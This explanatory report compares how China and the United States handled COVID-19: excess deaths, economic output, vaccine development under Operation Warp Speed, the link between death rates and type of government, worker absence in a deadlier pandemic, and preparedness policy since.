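China's government dropped nearly all controls on December 7, 2022, after protests in several cities and when the virus was already spreading despite the controls. Infections doubled about every 1.6 days. About nine in ten people caught the virus between mid-December and January 19, according to data from China's disease control center. Many pharmacies ran out of fever medicines, and a model for Shanghai projected a need for 74,000 hospital beds at the peak, far more than the city could provide. Officials did little open preparation for ending the controls, perhaps because it would have meant admitting that zero-COVID was temporary.

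### Why estimates of the exit wave differ

China reported about 81,000 hospital deaths from COVID-19 between December 9 and January 30, a count that excludes everyone who died at home. Earlier official counts were far lower because, until mid-January, they included only deaths from respiratory failure directly caused by the virus. Fung and colleagues found four national estimates of excess deaths, ranging from 0.71 million to 1.87 million, or 9 to 23 times the 81,000 reported. The lowest is from Huang, Li and Yin's *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023), and the highest is from *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (2023).

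| Evidence | Period | Expected deaths per day | Estimated deaths per day | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online searches about mourning and funerals | December–February | 24,400 | 32,300 | 0.71 million |
| A survey asking about deaths in the family | December–January | 21,800 | 43,500 | 1.35 million |
| University obituaries and online searches, ages 30 and over | December–January | 21,000 | 51,200 | 1.87 million |

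The fourth estimate, 0.92 million, uses obituaries to cover city dwellers only.

Fung and colleagues attribute the lowest estimate to its high number of expected deaths, 2.2 million compared with about 1.3 million in the other two studies. But most of that difference arises because the study with the lowest estimate covers three months instead of two. Using the survey's expected deaths per day would raise the lowest estimate only to about 0.95 million, so the estimates differ mainly because the methods produce different figures for how many people died.

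The most reliable evidence comes from official death records for one town and one district in Shanghai, where deaths were 154% and 174% above expected, which suggests that the higher national estimates are plausible. However, the town's normal death rate is about one and a half times the national rate, so its residents must be unusually old. A national total of around a million or more seems likely, but no one outside the government can be much more exact. A government that leaves a million deaths out of its statistics may also have trouble counting its surviving power engineers after a catastrophe.

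### The American response

Early testing failed in the United States. In February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent laboratories a test with a faulty component, and federal rules stopped hospitals and universities from using their own tests until February 29. By late February the CDC had tested fewer than 500 people, not counting those evacuated from abroad, while South Korea had tested more than 50,000. The virus spread through New York for weeks before officials knew how common it was.

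The United States was also short of protective equipment. The federal stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, and the health department thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. President Trump told governors to find their own supplies, so states bid against each other, against hospitals and sometimes against federal agencies. After Massachusetts lost an order of three million masks at a port in New York, its governor borrowed the New England Patriots' team plane to fetch about a million from China.

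Federal orders increased production, though more slowly than in China. The president used the Defense Production Act to make General Motors build ventilators, and the company and its partner delivered 30,000 in about five months. 3M raised its American output of N95 respirators from about 22 million a month in January to 95 million by late 2020. That was more N95s per day than China made in its February mask drive, but 3M took most of a year to reach that rate.

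States also chose their own rules on closures, masks and travel, and their death rates varied widely. According to *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, the yearly rate of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 was about 3,300 per million people in Mississippi and 310 in Hawaii. Idaho's rate was twice that of neighboring Washington. Rules explain only part of these differences, because residents' health and willingness to get vaccinated also varied, and Hawaii is easy to isolate.

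The federal government was much better at distributing money. Congress passed a relief law worth more than $2 trillion in March 2020. The unemployment rate rose from 3.5% in February to 14.8% in April, then fell to 6.3% by January 2021. Households spent much of the money on goods, many of them from Chinese factories that had reopened. After a catastrophe that ended trade, the same payments would mostly raise prices, because there would be fewer goods to buy.

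### How Operation Warp Speed worked

A drug company normally waits for the results of each trial before paying for the next stage, and builds most of its production capacity only when it expects approval. This avoids wasting money on a vaccine that fails, but it adds years. Operation Warp Speed, which the US health and defense departments announced on May 15, 2020, shifted that financial risk to the government, so companies overlapped trial phases and began large-scale production while trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose its money and throw away the doses.

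GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes six vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies. Backing several candidates raises the chance that at least one works. Suppose each has a 40% chance of working. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 95% (1 − 0.6^6). If both candidates using the same technology succeed or fail together, the probability is 78% (1 − 0.6^3), still about twice the chance of a single candidate.

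| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | The virus's genetic sequence becomes public |
| January 13 | Moderna and government scientists finalize their vaccine's design |
| March 16 | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| May 15 | The government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| December 11 | Regulators authorize the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
| December 14 | First vaccinations outside trials |
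| January 31, 2021 | Companies have released 63.7 million doses |

Moderna could start so quickly because it makes vaccines from messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that lead the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. Its scientists could design the vaccine from the virus's genetic sequence alone, without growing the virus. The first two authorized vaccines both used mRNA and were about 95% effective against illness in trials.

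The government had committed about $13 billion to the program by the end of 2020. The American economy produced roughly $900 billion less that year than it would have with 2% growth, or about $17 billion a week. The program would have paid for itself if it brought the economic recovery forward by one week, even without counting the lives it saved.

COVID-19 vaccines took longer to produce than to invent. The original US target was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. GAO found that companies were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. Officials gave 18 supply contracts priority under the Defense Production Act, sent 16 defense staff to check quality at two plants, and sped up visas for foreign technicians who had to install imported machines. Pfizer's partner BioNTech is German, and the effort began with a viral genome sequence from Shanghai.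 An isolated United States would have found each of these steps harder.

Paying several teams to develop the same product before anyone knows which version will work could also help in other parts of a recovery, such as replacing an imported chip-making material. It would help less with electrical transformers, because engineers already know how to make them and the shortage is of factories and steel.

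### The two records side by side

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Excess deaths per million people, 2020–2021 | about 3,400 | about 13 |
| Deaths per million people, 2022 to February 2023 | about 740 (COVID-19 deaths registered in 2022) | 500–1,330 (excess deaths in the exit wave) |
| Deepest fall in output from late 2019 | about 9%, in the second quarter of 2020 | about 10%, in the first quarter of 2020 |
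| Output back to its earlier level | early 2021 | second quarter of 2020 |
| Total growth from 2019 to 2022 | about 6% | about 14% |
| Time from published sequence to a vaccine with trial results | 11 months | nearly 12 months |
| Effectiveness of that vaccine in trials | about 95% | 79% |
| Old people fully vaccinated, late 2022 | over 90% of those over 65 | about 66% of those over 80 |

The United States lost roughly three to eight times as many people per million as China did, even counting the wave of deaths that followed the end of zero-COVID. If China had matched the American death rate in 2020 and 2021, about 4.8 million people there would have died in those two years. Zero-COVID succeeded for its first two years, but China made the mistake of keeping it without preparing for its end.

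China also regained its lost output about three quarters earlier than the United States, but then gave up much of that advantage. If both economies had kept growing at their 2019 rates, China's would have been about 4% larger in 2022 than it was, and the American economy about 1% larger. Part of China's shortfall came from its property slump, and its official growth figures may be too high. Still, after restarting quickly, China went through almost a year of avoidable disruption.

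The United States had a better vaccine than China but did not use it as fully as it could have, and many of the Americans who died had refused free vaccination. *Lessons learned and lessons missed*, which compares 40 industrialized countries, estimates that the United States had 623,100 excess deaths in the year to mid-February 2021. That was 44% of the total for the 40 countries, though the United States had a third of their population. American excess deaths reached about 1.13 million by the end of 2021, so nearly half probably occurred after vaccination had begun.

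The American deaths also fell more heavily on people of working age. *Missing Americans* compared the United States with 21 other wealthy countries and calculated that if American death rates had matched the average of those countries, the rate under age 65 would have risen only a tenth as much from 2019 to 2021. Poor health before the pandemic partly caused this. In 2019 the United States already had 636,000 more deaths than it would have had at the death rates of 17 other rich countries, according to *Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries*.

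### Did the type of government matter?

Autocracy does not explain China's low death toll, because other countries did not follow a pattern of autocracies doing well and democracies badly. The table gives yearly rates for 2020 and 2021, so the American figure is about half the two-year total above. A negative number means fewer people died than expected.

| | Excess deaths per million people per year | Political system |
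|---|---|---|
| Australia | −376 | Democracy |
| Singapore | −158 | Elections, but one dominant party |
| New Zealand | −93 | Democracy |
| China | about 6 | One-party state |
| South Korea | 44 | Democracy |
| Japan | 441 | Democracy |
| Canada | 605 | Democracy |
| United States | 1,793 | Democracy |
| Russia | 3,746 | Autocracy |
| Belarus | 4,831 | Autocracy |
| Bulgaria | 6,473 | Democracy |

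These figures depend on the model. A later analysis, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, finds that Japan had slightly fewer deaths than expected, rather than 111,000 more. But no reasonable adjustment would put Russia ahead of South Korea.

The successful countries mostly closed their borders early and tested widely, and several had learned from earlier outbreaks such as SARS. Most are islands or, like South Korea, have only one land border, which is closed. China's success is more impressive because it borders 14 countries and has more than a billion people. No large democracy matched it. But Canada, a federal democracy like the United States, with which it shares the world's longest land border, had a third of the American death rate, so democracy and federalism did not make the American failure inevitable.

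Regime type is somewhat more useful for explaining concealment. Belarus, for example, reported 5,580 COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, when its excess deaths were about 85,600. But regime type does not explain China's poor exit from zero-COVID, because Singapore is also dominated by one party and reopened well. Singapore vaccinated most of its old people first and then relaxed its rules in stages. Australia and New Zealand did much the same. China did worse because its leaders had tied their own prestige to zero-COVID and few officials could safely tell them to change course.

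### A much deadlier disease

China's greater power to confine people would matter less against a disease that killed a tenth or more of those it infected, because people would stay home without orders. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location data to study visits to American businesses in the spring of 2020. Visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that, because most people were already avoiding the virus. With a deadlier disease, the hard task would be getting electricians, truck drivers and water engineers to go to work.

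Many workers might refuse to come in. In 2005 Qureshi and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 health workers in and around New York City, and only 48% said they would be willing to work during an outbreak of SARS, which killed about one in ten patients. Many of the others would probably have come in anyway, as most health workers did in 2020. But power station workers did not choose a job that involves working with sick people, so they may feel less obliged to take the risk.

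COVID-19 caused a smaller version of this problem in American slaughterhouses. Infections and absences closed many plants in April 2020, and at the low point the country slaughtered about 40% fewer pigs than a year earlier. On April 28, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to keep the plants open. The order did not require workers to come in, and production recovered over the following weeks as companies added barriers, masks and tests.

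China's exit wave is a better test of mass absence. If nine in ten workers catch a disease over 35 days and each misses ten days, about 26% are absent on an average day (0.9 × 10 ÷ 35), and more at the peak. Spreading the same infections over six months would reduce the average to about 5%. In December 2022 China's industrial output was 1.3% higher than a year earlier by official figures, and the country had no large blackouts. Industry can apparently withstand a few weeks with a quarter of its workers ill. But these workers came back, and a disease that killed many of them or frightened them away from work for a year would be far more damaging.

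Some workplaces kept operating by having their staff live on site, which Chinese officials called a closed loop. SMIC ran its Shanghai fabs this way during the 2022 lockdown. American companies did it on a smaller scale with volunteers. In 2020, 37 people who control New York State's power grid lived at work for weeks, and 43 workers stayed inside a Pennsylvania plant for 28 days to make material for masks and gowns. A plant with five rotating crews could run for a while with only two, each working 12-hour shifts.

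Closed loops work only while the staff trust them. At Foxconn's iPhone factory in Zhengzhou, infections spread inside the loop in October 2022, and thousands of frightened workers climbed the fences and walked home. The same thing could happen at a fab or a coal mine. Data centers need far fewer people on site, so a severe pandemic should disrupt running AI models less than making chips.

A vaccine would probably arrive too late for the first wave of a new pandemic. The COVID-19 vaccines took eleven months, which was extremely fast, and most working-age adults waited several months longer for their doses. Until a vaccine was available, both countries would depend on respirators, tests and isolation, which would favor China because of its ability to produce and organize at scale. The United States would have the advantage later if it could again make a better vaccine, but it has since weakened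 some of the institutions that produced the last one.

### Changes since the pandemic

Warp Speed left no permanent successor. *Maintaining Warp Speed* praises the program's central leadership, which could approve spending quickly, but notes that it was temporary and dealt only with COVID-19. By January 2022, the health department had taken over the work without replacing the military specialists who had helped run it, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022).

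The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then cut funding for mRNA vaccine development. In May 2025 it canceled a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. In August 2025 HHS announced it was ending 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million and would start no new ones in its emergency development program. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu.

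Protection against infection did fade within months, but protection against severe illness lasted longer. In its decision, the department also overlooked the main advantage of mRNA vaccines in a new pandemic, which is speed. The alternatives it prefers include whole-virus vaccines such as CoronaVac, which manufacturers can only make by growing large quantities of virus.

American companies still have the skills to make mRNA vaccines. A federal panel has backed Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *Moderna’s mRNA flu vaccine gets thumbs up from federal vaccine panel*. A future government could therefore restart emergency vaccine work faster than if the industry had disappeared, though it would have fewer tested designs to start from.

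The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) on January 22, 2026. The Associated Press's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* (2026) reports that officials had not decided how to replace lost access to other countries' data, which could give early warning of a pandemic. The CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to WHO's handling of COVID-19 and its lack of independence from member states. WHO depended on what China told it in January 2020, but leaving does not give American officials better access to Chinese hospitals.

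Federal health agencies think they are badly short of money for emergency preparedness. In July 2026 they proposed spending $53.3 billion on it over three years, compared with about $20 billion if funding stays flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The annual budget for the national stockpile would rise from $750 million to $2.1 billion in 2027. Congress would have to approve the money.

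China has tried to correct some of its failures. It created a national disease control agency in 2021, and a revised infectious disease law took effect in September 2025. The law forbids officials to interfere with outbreak reports and protects people who report a suspected outbreak in good faith, even if they are wrong. As written, the law would have protected Li Wenliang. But the Communist Party still controls the police, the courts and the press, and China has not yet had to apply the law to an outbreak as politically embarrassing as the one in Wuhan.

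China also has its own mRNA vaccines now. Regulators authorized the first, from the drugmaker CSPC, in March 2023, about a month after the exit wave had subsided. Chinese developers have less experience than Moderna or BioNTech in making hundreds of millions of doses, so the United States probably remains ahead, though by less than in 2020. China still has a large advantage in making masks, tests and other simple supplies.
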